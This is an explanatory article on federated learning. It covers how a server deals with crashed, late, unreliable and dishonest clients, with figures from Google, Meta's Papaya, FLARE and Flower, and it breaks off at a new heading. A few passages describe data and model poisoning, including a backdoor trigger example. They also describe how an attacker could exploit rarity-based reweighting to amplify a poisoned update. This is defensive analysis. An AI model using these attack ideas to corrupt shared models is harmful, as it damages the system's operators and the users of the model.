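# Identifying dishonest, failed and dropped-out clients in federated learning

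## What does the server see of its clients, and what can go wrong with one?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server holds the model. The owners' machines, called clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes. A client can be a phone, a sensor, or a computer at a hospital or bank. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because the words people type and the photos they take are good training data but are often too private or too large to upload. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard, where one next-word model trained for five days on the typing of about 1.5 million users, according to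 *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019).

The server never sees the clients' data, which protects privacy but leaves the server little to check their work against. Clients often go wrong: phones run out of battery, connections drop, software bugs turn updates into noise, and occasionally someone sends a bad update on purpose.

### One round of federated averaging

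Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the available clients. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on free Wi-Fi.
2. Those clients download the global model (the shared model that the server maintains) and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. For each small batch of examples $b$ it changes the model's parameters $w$ to $w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ measures the model's error on the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It may go through its data several times.
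4. Each client sends back its update, the difference between the model it ends with and the model it downloaded. The server collects updates until it has enough or time runs out.
5. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. Write $w_t$ for the global model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of examples that client trained on, and $n$ for the total over all clients that delivered. Then

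$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k$$

The server cannot count a client's examples. In the pseudo-code for Google's system, each client reports its own count, $n_k$, with its update, so the server cannot verify the client's weight in the average.

### What reaches the server

Google's 2019 design shows how much a server can learn about its clients without seeing their data. A phone that is ready to take part opens a connection and keeps it open for the round, so the server can check that the phone is still there. The server can also time each phase. The phone uploads its update and weight, some quality metrics such as the model's error, and a health log that records how long training ran, how much memory it used, which errors occurred, and the phone's model and software version. The log also marks each stage of the session, which helps identify the cause of an error. An error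 during upload suggests a network problem, while an error just after training starts suggests a problem with the model.

The training examples never leave the phone, and the server cannot watch the computation or directly confirm that the client ran the training program it was sent. The server itself measures only the connection and the timing, and it relies on the client's report for everything else. Google's system uses remote attestation, through which Android confirms that the device and the app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues expect this to give some protection against compromised phones, but they do not address content farms, where people use genuine phones to steer the model.

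Even the server's measurements need careful interpretation. For one group of phones, 75% of training sessions ended normally, 22% ended with the phone trying to upload after the server had stopped accepting results, and 2% broke off early. Overbooking explains most of the late uploads, because the server typically invites 130% of the phones it needs and stops once it has enough, which leaves a surplus of 30 in 130, or 23%. Counting lateness against those phones would penalise them for the server's overbooking.

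Privacy measures further limit what the server sees of its clients. The phones in Google's system take part anonymously, and the server never writes an individual phone's update to disk. *Applied Federated Learning* (2022), another design for mobile devices, adds statistical noise to the metrics and uploads event logs without user identifiers. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging does not require knowing who sent an update, so clients could send updates over an anonymising network such as Tor, and they saw no reason to keep an update after applying it. These measures protect privacy, but they also discard the information needed for a client record, meaning whatever the server keeps about a client from round to round, such as its absences, lateness and past updates. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, hides the individual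 updates as well.

### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

How good a record the server can keep of each client depends on who the clients are. In cross-device learning, they are phones or sensors. There can be up to ten billion of them, and about 50 to 5,000 train in a given round. The server cannot address a particular client, and a client will probably take part only once in training a given model. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the participants in a round to fail or drop out. In cross-silo learning, the clients are a few organisations, typically 2 to 100. They have names, are almost always available and can take part in every round.

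So a cross-silo server can build up a long record on each client. It also needs that record more than a cross-device server does, because a malicious hospital among ten can attack in every round, whereas a malicious phone among millions may get only one chance and have little effect when it does. A missing client also matters more in the cross-silo setting. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2026), in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality*, note that a cross-device server can easily use other phones instead, while a missing organisation may have no substitute, because there are few others and its data may be unlike theirs.

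Data that differ in this way from client to client are called non-IID, where IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". McMahan and colleagues define the distinction precisely. Let $f(w)$ be the model's average error over all clients' examples and $F_k(w)$ its average error over the examples of client $k$. If each client held a random sample of the examples, the expected value of $F_k(w)$ would be $f(w)$. In the non-IID case, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$.

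Clients' data can differ in several ways. Some labels are more common for some clients than for others. For example, kangaroos appear mostly in photos from Australia or zoos. Inputs with the same label can vary, as when two people write the same word with a different slant. The same input can have different correct answers, because the most likely next word in a sentence depends on the region and the person. Some clients also have far more data than others. Training on a client's data fits the model more closely to that data, so honest clients' updates differ, sometimes widely. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, warn that outlier detection may have difficulty distinguishing this natural variation from an attack.

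### Faults, from silence to sabotage

Faults can be ordered by how much freedom they leave the faulty client. In the mildest faults, the client delivers nothing. A crashed client stops working altogether, while a client hit by a network failure may go on training, but its message never arrives. Both are dropouts, because a dropout is a selected client's failure to deliver its update in a round, whatever the cause. Lateness is the next mildest fault. A straggler does its work properly but delivers after the deadline, if the server has set one, so the server may treat it as a dropout for that round.

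Some clients deliver something wrong. In distributed computing, a client that may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction, is called Byzantine. The malfunction can be mundane, such as Stricker and colleagues' example of a client that computes accuracy when the server asked for precision. Avent and colleagues mention bugs in data preparation that invert the pixels of an image or run words together, which a server without access to the data cannot observe directly. Other clients run correct software on poor data, such as images from a low-resolution camera or labels that come from mistaken taps on a screen. An unreliable client is an honest one whose updates look odd because its data or hardware is poor.

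The first kind of client that cheats is the free rider, which sends a made-up update without training, to obtain the finished model or a reward. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues class free riding as exploitative rather than malicious, because the aim is gain, not damage.

Damage is the aim of poisoning, which corrupts the global model through altered training data or altered updates. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates the goals:

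- Untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse on everything.
- Targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a small number of chosen samples.
- Backdoor poisoning makes it err on any input that carries a chosen trigger. An attacker might put a small mark on training photos of green cars and label them "bird"; later, the same mark on any green car produces the same mistake.

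Avent and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, and much of the literature is equally imprecise. The important distinction for a server is between these attacks and untargeted poisoning, which usually shows up as a drop in the model's test scores. Targeted and backdoor attacks are designed to leave those scores nearly intact.

An attacker can reach any of these goals by data poisoning, which means changing the examples and then training normally, or by model poisoning, which means changing the update directly. Because poisoned data also takes effect through a changed update, model poisoning is at least as powerful. Avent and colleagues conjecture that it is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result.

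This is an order of freedom and not of measured harm. A crash at the wrong hospital can do more damage than a clumsy attack. Nor can the server read the fault off from what arrives, because most symptoms have both an innocent and a deliberate explanation:

| What the server observes | Possible accident | Possible choice or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Flat battery, crash, cut network | The user leaves; an attacker withholds the update |
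| A late update | Slow processor, large dataset | Deliberate stalling |
| Random-looking parameters | Broken data pipeline, failed training | A free rider, or an attacker adding noise |
| An update unlike the others | Rare but genuine data, poor labels | Poisoning |
| Nothing unusual | None: the client trained honestly | A well-made backdoor |

Silence is the most ambiguous client behaviour. Google's training software runs only while the phone is idle, charging and on free Wi-Fi, so picking up the phone to answer a message is enough to cause a dropout, and phones drop out more by day than by night. Yet Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list both dropout and straggling among the attacks that an insider can mount. Random parameters are almost as ambiguous. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) tests its defence against three client "malfunctions". Two are standard attacks, adding random noise to the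 model and reversing its sign. In the third, the client submits randomly initialised weights, which represents a broken pipeline or failed training. A client that deliberately skipped training could submit the same thing.

### Ten clients

The server should treat a client that sends nothing differently from one that sends a false update. Suppose, for example, that the model has one parameter, ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and the correct update is 1.

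If one client sends nothing, the other nine still average 1, provided the server divides by nine. Dividing by ten would count the missing update as zero and give 0.9. If the tenth client instead sends −100, the average is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, and the model moves about nine times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. The tenth client can produce any average $m$ by sending $10m - 9$. If the server accepts whatever weights clients report, the tenth client can also do damage without an extreme update. It can send −1 and claim nine times as much data as each of the others, which makes the weighted average (9 − 9)/18 = 0 and leaves the model unchanged.

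The example assumed that all ten clients would have sent the same thing. Under that assumption, a lying client does severe damage, while a missing one does none.

The model might also have a second parameter that matters only for recognising a rare disease, and the tenth client might be the only hospital with such patients. If the correct average update for this parameter is also 1, and the other nine clients send 0 because they have nothing to contribute, the tenth must send 10. If it drops out, the average is 0 and the model learns nothing about the disease. The server cannot detect this loss from the average of the remaining updates. *Federated Learning* (Li, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect among phones. Devices in remote areas may drop out more often because of poor connections, and a server that simply ignores them ends up with a model biased towards well-connected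 users.

When the tenth hospital does deliver, its 10 is the most suspicious number in the round because the other nine are 0. Robust aggregation combines updates by a rule, such as taking the median, that a few extreme values cannot move far. It would have handled the −100 well, since the median of nine 1s and one −100 is 1. But the median of nine 0s and one 10 is 0, so the result misses the disease again, even though the client is present and honest.

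### Two ways to be wrong

A detector that flags suspicious clients has a false positive rate, the share of honest clients it wrongly flags, and a false negative rate, the share of malicious clients it misses. Adjusting the detector's threshold to lower one rate usually raises the other.

The false positive and false negative rates aren't enough to tell how likely a flag is to be correct, because that also depends on the proportion of clients that are malicious. With 1,000 honest clients, 10 malicious ones, a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%, a detector flags 50 honest clients and 9 malicious ones, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a detector that never flags anyone would classify about 99% of these clients correctly.

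It also matters whether a rate applies to a single round or to a client's whole history. If a detector wrongly flags an honest client in 5% of rounds, independently each time, a server that expels clients at the first flag will lose about 64% of its honest clients within 20 rounds.

Unreliable clients do not fit this scheme well. They are honest, so flagging one counts as a false positive, even when excluding its blurry photos would have improved the model.

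## How does the server tell a crashed client from a slow one?

Until an update arrives, a crashed client and a slow one look the same to the server, because neither has sent anything. The server usually sets a timeout and then carries on without any client that has not answered. A client that misses the timeout may still only be slow, and if messages can take arbitrarily long, no timeout is long enough to rule that out.

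Suppose the server waits 60 seconds for a client's update. In one case the client crashes as soon as it receives the model. In another it works normally, but its update takes 61 seconds to arrive. The server receives nothing during the wait in either case, so any rule it uses must classify the client the same way in both, and will be wrong in one. If the server waits 600 seconds instead, it has the same problem with an update that takes 601.

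### Completeness and accuracy

A network is asynchronous if there is no upper limit on how long a message takes, how far clocks drift or how long a machine needs for one step. In such a network, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the machines will agree on a decision if even one of them may crash. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg traced this impossibility to the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from one that is only "very slow". They proposed using failure detectors that can make mistakes. Such a detector keeps a list of machines it suspects of having crashed, and it can take a machine off the list again.

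Chandra and Toueg characterise a detector by its completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that every machine that crashes eventually goes on its list of suspects and stays there. Accuracy limits false suspicions, and in its strongest form, no machine goes on the list before it crashes. That is hard to achieve in practice, so they also define weaker forms. One allows any number of early mistakes as long as, after some point, no working machine is on the list. Either property is easy to get alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every machine or accurate by suspecting none.

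Their practical example uses heartbeats, short messages that each machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. The detector suspects a machine when its heartbeat is overdue. If the heartbeat arrives later, the detector withdraws the suspicion and gives that machine more time from then on. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the allowance eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop, but in a fully asynchronous network they may never stop. The longer allowance is already a small client record, since it shows that the detector once wrongly suspected that machine.

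The theory fits federated learning imperfectly. In Chandra and Toueg's model, a crashed machine never comes back, whereas a phone with a flat battery may be back in an hour. Guarantees that hold only "eventually" are also of little use to a server whose rounds last a few minutes. Isis, an older system that they mention, is closer to what federated servers do. When it wrongly suspected that a machine had crashed, it forced the machine to crash, which made the suspicion correct. A server that rejects a late upload does something similar, because the client becomes a dropout for that round even if it was working.

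### Suspicion by degrees

A yes-or-no verdict is awkward when different actions call for different levels of confidence. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the verdict with a number that grows as the silence continues. Let $t$ be the time since a machine's last heartbeat, and $P_{\text{later}}(t)$ the probability that the gap between two heartbeats lasts longer than $t$. Then

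$$\varphi = -\log_{10} P_{\text{later}}(t)$$

If the probability estimate is right, a server that suspects a client once $\varphi$ reaches 1 will be wrong about 10% of the time. With a threshold of 2 it will be wrong about 1% of the time, and with 3 about 0.1%. The detector estimates the probability from recent gaps, usually the last 1,000, which it assumes follow a normal distribution.

The same silence can therefore give a different $\varphi$ for different clients. Suppose two clients send a heartbeat every 10 seconds on average, a regular one with a standard deviation of 1 second and an erratic one with a standard deviation of 5. After 14 seconds of silence, $\varphi$ is about 4.5 for the regular client and 0.7 for the erratic one.

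Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master computer that hands out jobs to workers and uses several thresholds for $\varphi$. When a silent worker's $\varphi$ passes a low threshold, the master stops sending it new jobs. At a moderate threshold the master gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high one it removes the worker from its list. A federated server could likewise stop inviting a client long before deleting the client's record.

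The detector ran for a week on an internet connection between Switzerland and Japan, with about ten heartbeats a second. Neither computer failed, so every suspicion was a mistake. The network lost only 0.4% of 5.8 million heartbeats, but it lost them in bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes. Mistakes were far more common than the formula predicts, because it uses a normal distribution, which badly underestimates how often long gaps between heartbeats occur. Until the threshold reached roughly 8 to 12, a single lost heartbeat was enough to trigger a suspicion. A threshold of 8 should mean one mistake in a hundred million, yet the network had 814 separate losses, about one for every 7,000 heartbeats.

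The number is still useful for ranking clients if the server sets its thresholds from experience. Calculating it also requires a history of the gaps between heartbeats. At one heartbeat every 10 seconds, collecting 1,000 gaps takes nearly three hours, which is easy with a hospital's server but usually impossible with a phone that connects for a few minutes.

### How Google's server handled silence

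Google's 2019 production system mostly did not try to tell crashed clients from slow ones. It set limits on each phase of a round, and the round could succeed without the server knowing why a phone was missing.

In the selection phase, the server waits until its target number of phones have checked in or a time limit expires. If time runs out, it starts the round only when a minimum share of the target has checked in. In the configuration phase, it sends out the model and ignores any phone that fails to respond. If too few phones report back before the reporting phase ends, it abandons the round, and training resumes from the last completed round.

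Engineers diagnosed failures afterwards from the phones' logs, which help to separate network faults from faults in the model. Google's software turned the logged stages of each session into a short string of symbols, and engineers charted how often each string occurred across all phones. Bonawitz and colleagues report that their monitoring found training running when it should not have been, and dropout rates much higher than expected. But the logs carried no personal identifiers, and a phone has to be working and connected to send its log. Engineers could use the logs to explain a wave of failures, but the server could not use them during a round to determine whether a particular phone was coming back.

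Across Google's production system, 6% to 10% of phones dropped out on average because of computation errors, network failures or a change in eligibility, such as someone unplugging the phone. In one group of phones, mostly in a single time zone, 2% of sessions stopped early after training had begun. This figure is lower partly because it covers fewer causes and only one group. The same group had many late uploads, mostly because of overbooking.

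### Inviting more clients than the round needs

Overbooking, usually called over-selection, lets a round succeed even when some clients drop out. Suppose the server needs 100 updates and each client has an independent 10% chance of dropping out. If the server invites 110 clients, on average only 99 will return an update, and the round will fall short more than half the time.

Google usually invites 130% of the clients a round needs. If a round needs 100 clients and 10% of those invited drop out, the server invites 130 and 117 deliver on average. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{130 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}$, or about 3.4, so 100 is five standard deviations below the average. Fewer than one round in 100,000 would fall short.

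That is more protection than dropouts alone require, since inviting 120 clients would be enough in about 99% of rounds. The surplus is also meant to shorten rounds. With 117 clients on course to deliver, the server can stop after the fastest 100 without waiting for the rest.

The share of invited clients that the server rejects for lateness also depends on the dropout rate, and it rises as fewer clients drop out. At 10% dropout, 13 of the 130 invited clients disappear and 17 (13%) upload too late. At 2% dropout, fewer than 3 disappear and about 27 (21%) upload too late, which is close to the 22% that Google recorded.

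The drawback of over-selection is that the clients it discards are not a random sample. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Meta built for training on phones. Training times differed by a factor of more than 100 between phones, and the slowest phones often had the most data. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round, the round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed. With 30% over-selection, rounds were much faster, but the model rarely learned from the people who typed most.

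### Aggregation without rounds

Papaya can also run without rounds, using buffered asynchronous aggregation. Clients start and finish at different times, and the server adds each update to a buffer as it arrives. Once the buffer holds a set number $K$ of updates, the server applies them to the global model and starts a new buffer. As soon as a client finishes or fails, another takes its place. Training doesn't wait for slow clients, so the server no longer has to decide quickly whether one has crashed.

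The price is staleness. A slow client may finish work on a version of the model that the server has since replaced several times. Papaya counts the replacements, $s$, and multiplies the update's usual weight by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s}}$$

An update three versions old gets half its usual weight, and one eight versions old gets a third. In a typical configuration, 1,300 phones train at once and $K$ is 100, so the server replaces the model about 13 times while an average phone trains. A phone ten times slower would be about 130 versions behind, and its update would get roughly a third of the weight of an average phone's. Papaya stops any client whose staleness exceeds a set maximum, so the server still enforces a deadline, but measures it in model versions instead of seconds. Accepting old updates also gives an attacker more choice about when to send one.

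Huba and colleagues compared the methods by training a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. They measured perplexity, a score for language models on which lower is better, after one million client updates:

| Method | Perplexity, all clients | Perplexity, clients at the 99th percentile for amount of data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, waiting for everyone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 hours |
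| Rounds with 30% over-selection | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 hours |
| Buffered asynchronous | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 hours |

Over-selection made the score for clients with the most data 53% worse. The asynchronous method was as fast as over-selection and had the best scores, partly because it kept the slow phones and partly because it updates the model more often. In a separate test, it reached a target error 4.3 times as fast as rounds with over-selection, and Huba and colleagues attribute about half of that gain to the more frequent updates.

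Papaya still needs to detect failures in both its own servers and phones. The servers that combine the updates, called aggregators, send heartbeats to a coordinator. If an aggregator misses several heartbeats, the coordinator assumes it has failed and moves its tasks to other aggregators. An undetected failure would stop training for every client that aggregator serves. Papaya also treats a phone as inactive after missed heartbeats, which frees its place for another phone. A brief loss of connection does not count as a dropout, because the phone's work belongs to a session that can outlast the connection.

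### What current frameworks do

Most organisations that use federated learning rely on an existing framework, and its default settings determine how long a client may stay silent. In NVIDIA FLARE, a widely used framework, a client sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and the server considers it dead after 600 seconds without one, according to NVIDIA's reference documentation. The default limit in Flower, another widely used framework, is about one minute, so a client that has been silent for five minutes counts as offline in Flower but alive in FLARE.

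Heartbeats are also separate from the deadline for the work. FLARE's standard training procedure has no time limit by default. Once a minimum number of clients have replied, the server waits another 10 seconds for the rest. If the minimum equals the number of clients, one hospital whose training has frozen but which still sends heartbeats can hold up the round indefinitely. If the minimum is lower, a healthy hospital can miss the round by a few seconds.

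A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends it is running, so the server can mistake a client whose training has stalled for a working one. It can also mark a working client as dead. NVIDIA's *Timeout Troubleshooting Guide* lists long training runs that block the heartbeat as a common reason for this. The guide recommends a longer timeout, which makes the server slower to detect real crashes.

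A program on the client's own machine can tell a crashed training program from a slow one more easily than the server can. If FLARE started the training program itself, it can check directly whether that program is still running. Otherwise it relies on heartbeats and, by default, allows 30 seconds without one. Local checks don't help if the whole machine loses power, and the server still depends on the client to report truthfully.

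FLARE also has separate time limits for fetching a task, starting the training program, training and returning the result, so the limit that expires shows where the client got stuck. When a transfer stalls, FLARE by default logs a warning after 45 seconds and leaves the connection open. An operator can set it to close the connection after three consecutive failed checks, which is a simple version of the graded response that Hayashibara and colleagues proposed. For large jobs, NVIDIA suggests tolerating some absences from the start, for example by requiring only 138 of 144 clients.

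Flower's server waits until a minimum number of clients have connected and then samples a set fraction of them for each round. The default timeout in Flower's standard averaging procedure is 3,600 seconds. If a client's heartbeat stops, the server records a failure and continues the round after about a minute instead of waiting for the full timeout.

That record can mislead, as a case on Flower's support forum shows. In *Client loses connection to Flower server after long HPC runs*, a student was training with five clients on a university computing cluster. After about seven hours, one client stopped reconnecting. Its log showed repeated failures to reach the server, and both the student and a helper on the forum thought the network was at fault. The student then turned off automatic retries, which made the client stop at the first error and display it. The cause was a corrupted program file,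 which the student eventually traced to another process writing to the same machine's memory. On the server, the corrupted file looked the same as a network failure, because in both cases the client stops responding.

### When clients fail together

Clients often drop out together because they share a Wi-Fi network or a power supply, or because their owners go to bed at the same time. The over-selection calculations assumed that they drop out independently. Suppose instead that the 130 invited clients form 13 groups of ten, and each group has a 10% chance of failing as a whole. On average 117 clients still deliver, but the standard deviation rises from 3.4 to 10.8. The round now falls short whenever four or more groups fail, which happens about once in 29 rounds instead of less than once in 100,000.

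In *Robust Synchronisation for Federated Learning in The Face of Correlated Device Failure*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) studied this problem using a published record of when 1,000 phones were charging and on Wi-Fi. More than 60% of the phones were available less than half the time, and 213 were available less than 5% of the time. Behfar and Mortier used these patterns in an emulated system of ten clients. In one version, each client failed independently. In the other, if the correlation between two clients' availability exceeded a threshold, the failure of one made the other fail too.

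The number of working clients fell gradually as the probability of failure rose when failures were independent, but changed abruptly when they were linked. With linked failures, all ten clients failed at thresholds of 0.4 and below, while two survived at 0.6, six at 0.7 and all ten at 0.8. This exaggerates the effect of correlation, because the linking rule adds failures as well as grouping them. The test's accuracy figures don't show how much damage the failures did, because they leave out any class of image that no working client had trained on. In one run, the only surviving client had trained on just one of the ten classes, and the reported accuracy was 85%, which would drop to 8.5% if the missing classes were counted as errors.

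Their remedy, AW-PSP, uses each client's history to decide whom to invite. It starts from a method that selects clients at random with probability $p$ and changes the probability for client $i$ to

$$p_i' = p\,[A_i + (1 - A_i)\,\beta_i]\,(1 - \rho_i)$$

Here $A_i$ measures how reliably the client has recently computed and communicated, $\beta_i$ is the share of its failures from which it recovered, and $\rho_i$ is a penalty for failing together with its neighbours. Suppose two clients that a single round could not tell apart both have $A_i = 0.6$ and no penalty. One has recovered from every failure, so its $\beta_i$ is 1 and it keeps the full probability $p$. The other has not come back since it first failed, so its $\beta_i$ is 0 and its probability falls to $0.6p$.

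Behfar and Mortier compared AW-PSP with random selection and with Oort, an earlier method for choosing clients, on image recognition. There were 100 clients, each holding only two of ten classes. Without added correlation between failures, AW-PSP reached an accuracy of 33.8%, against 27.9% for random selection and 24.7% for Oort. At the highest level of correlation, the figures were 29.8%, 26.8% and 24.9%, so AW-PSP's lead over random selection halved. AW-PSP lost 11.8% of its accuracy and random selection lost 3.6%. On accuracy, this contradicts Behfar and Mortier's conclusion that correlated failures affect AW-PSP less than random selection. The evidence for AW-PSP is stronger on fairness. At the highest correlation, the variance between classes in the model's average error was 0.38 with AW-PSP, 1.29 with random selection and 3.09 with Oort.

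It is hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from predicting failures, because AW-PSP also chooses clients to cover as many classes as possible, which directly improves the balance between classes. Choosing clients this way requires the server to know which classes each client holds. The experiment also does not test whether the method can distinguish a crash from a delay, because it treats any client that takes more than 100 milliseconds to answer a network probe as failed.

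## How much harm do missing clients do, by accident or by design?

A missing client can stall the round if the server waits for it, or bias the model if the server continues without it. Over-selection, for instance, avoids the stall but leaves the slow clients' data out of the model. The harm from this bias depends on which clients are missing, and an attacker who can choose them does far more damage than accidental dropouts usually do.

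### Waiting, or going on without them

Suppose each client has its own fixed probability of being available in any round, independently of the others. If the server picks a client that is available 1% of the time and waits for it to respond, the wait will average 100 rounds.

*Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) analyses how waiting for unavailable clients affects the total length of training. Let $p_i$ be the availability of client $i$, and $p_{\min}$ the lowest availability of any client. If the server waits for every client it picks, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to $1/p_{\min}$. With the paper's method, which never waits, it grows with the average of $1/p_i$ over all clients. If 99 clients are available 90% of the time and one is available 1% of the time, $1/p_{\min}$ is 100, while the average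 is about 2.1.

Continuing without the missing clients does a different kind of harm, because it biases the model toward the clients that are available more often. Suppose the model has one parameter. Half the clients have data best fit by a value of 0, and the other half have data best fit by 1, so the best compromise is 0.5. If the first group is available in 90% of rounds and the second in only 30%, a server that averages the updates it receives will settle near 0.3/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.25. More rounds don't help, because the same imbalance recurs in each.

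If all the clients were available equally often, the model would still settle near 0.5, but more slowly. *Towards Flexible Device Participation in Federated Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the bias to unequal participation combined with non-IID data. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) gives examples in which changes in availability over time also bias federated averaging.

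### Accidents among a few clients

Two experiments with small groups of clients give different impressions of how serious accidental dropout is.

The more reassuring study, *Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023), trained a model to recognise weeds in images from three pastures. The images were meant for a spraying robot that can lose its network connection in a large field. Site A had about 60,000 samples, site B 30,000 and site C 6,000. In each test, one site dropped out at random, and its participation rate ranged from 100% down to 25%.

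At 75% participation, the model was barely affected. Even at 25%, accuracy fell by less than 15%. Site A mattered most. Lowering its participation from 50% to 25% reduced accuracy by almost 10%, compared with under 5% for site B or C.

Huang and colleagues also separated failed uploads from failed downloads. Failed uploads lowered accuracy by less than 4%, and failed downloads did more damage at every site. This is probably because a site that misses the download keeps training its old copy and uploads the result, which pulls the average towards an outdated model. After a failed upload, the server averages only the other sites' models. A failed download is also harder to notice, because the site's update still arrives on time.

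These results depend on how much the sites had in common. Sites A and B both had grass and all three weed species, and site C had grass and only one of the weeds, so no site was the only source of any class. The absences were also temporary, and a site that takes part in a quarter of 2,000 rounds still contributes 500 times.

*Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2025) tested a harsher case, in which one client, usually the one with the most data, took part in only two of the 20 training rounds. Between 4 and 10 clients trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes. The classes were spread moderately unevenly over the clients in some tests and very unevenly in others.

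Each client also tested the model on the 30% of its data that it had set aside for this purpose. When a client was missing, its test data were missing too, so on CIFAR-10 the model scored higher than it did with those data included. The server would therefore lack the data that showed how much the client's absence had harmed the model.

On CIFAR-100 with the moderate spread, the missing clients hardly changed the evaluation. The number of test images fell from 4,311 to 1,850, but every class was still present. When the spread was very uneven, the score was again inflated. A server that uses the score to decide when to stop training, or whether to deploy the model, could be misled in the cases where the clients' absence matters most.

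Timing also mattered. Stricker and colleagues let the same client take part in only the first two rounds, two in the middle or the last two. The model improved whenever the client was present, but lost the gain within a few rounds after it left. Taking part in the last two rounds therefore helped the final model more than taking part in the first two. The client was absent for 18 rounds in all three cases, so a count of absences would not show this difference.

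The absent client may also be harmed most. In an experiment with four clients on CIFAR-10, the finished model did much worse on the absent client's data than on the others'. The gap was smaller when other clients had similar data, which fits the mild losses in the pastures.

### Which absence costs most?

Stricker and colleagues tested whether the server could predict the most harmful absence from each client's Shapley value. This measure comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. In federated learning, it is the average improvement in the model when a client joins, taken over every order in which the clients could join. For $n$ clients, let $v(S)$ be the quality of the model that a group $S$ trains together. The value of client $i$ is

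$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all groups that do not include $i$.

For example, suppose hospitals A and B have equivalent data and hospital C has different data. A model trained on data from A, B or both reaches 50% accuracy. Training on C's data alone gives 30%, and adding data from A, B or both raises that to 80%. C always adds 30 points, so its value is 30. A adds 50 points if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its value is 25, and so is B's.

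A client's Shapley value can differ from the accuracy lost when that client drops out. A has a value of 25, but accuracy stays at 80% if only A drops out, because B can replace it. If A and B both drop out, accuracy falls by 50 points.

In the experiments, the client with the highest value after two rounds also did the most immediate damage by dropping out. The ranking of the other clients was less reliable. In one CIFAR-10 test with very uneven classes, a client had a value of −0.056, which suggests it was making the model worse. But by the last round, losing it did about as much damage as losing the most valuable client.

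Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten clients can form 1,024 groups, so Stricker and colleagues estimated the values from a sample of the orders in which clients could join, without retraining. Their server had its own test set, which they say most real servers lack.

### Giving rare clients more weight

One remedy for bias is to give more weight to clients that seldom appear. If the server multiplies each update by $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of the time that client $i$ is available, an update from a client available 30% of the time counts three times as much as one from a client available 90% of the time. In the earlier example, this brings the model back to 0.5.

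The server has to know each $p_i$, which it can estimate from past attendance. That estimate is only useful if the client's attendance stays similar, and it may change when, for example, a phone's owner changes jobs. The method also amplifies updates from clients that rarely attend, giving a weight of 100 to one with a 1% attendance record. A malicious client could therefore gain influence by staying away for most of the training and then returning with a poisoned update.

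Ruan and colleagues use a similar correction for clients that finish only part of their work. If the server asks for $E$ training steps and a client completes $s$, they multiply that client's usual weight by $E/s$. A client that completes three of five steps gets 5/3 of its usual weight. Without the correction, the model is biased towards clients with fast hardware.

They tested this with simulated clients whose behaviour came from recordings of real devices, including Raspberry Pi computers slowed down by other programs. Accepting partial work improved accuracy by 43.4% over discarding it on images of handwritten digits, when each client held only one digit and the clients' behaviour varied most. The extra weight added another 6.9%. Neither change made much difference when all the clients behaved alike.

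Weighting can't make up for a client that never sends an update. Its $s$ is always zero, and the model cannot converge to the best compromise for all clients. Ruan and colleagues therefore treat a permanent departure as a choice of training objective. The server can keep the departed client's data in the objective and accept a lasting bias, or drop that data and train for the clients that remain.

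Dropping a departed client from the training goal raises the error at first, because the model has to move towards a new goal, but the error then shrinks again. If the client leaves at round $\tau_0$ of $T$, dropping it gives a smaller final error than keeping it when the remaining time $T - \tau_0$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\Gamma \tau_0}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the client's data differ from the rest. For the same $\Gamma$, dropping a client that leaves at round 400 therefore takes about twice as many remaining rounds to pay off as dropping one that leaves at round 100. The rule measures error against whichever goal the server chooses. If the departed client is the only hospital with a rare disease, dropping it makes the error look smaller partly because the error no longer includes failures to recognise that disease.

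### Reusing a client's last update

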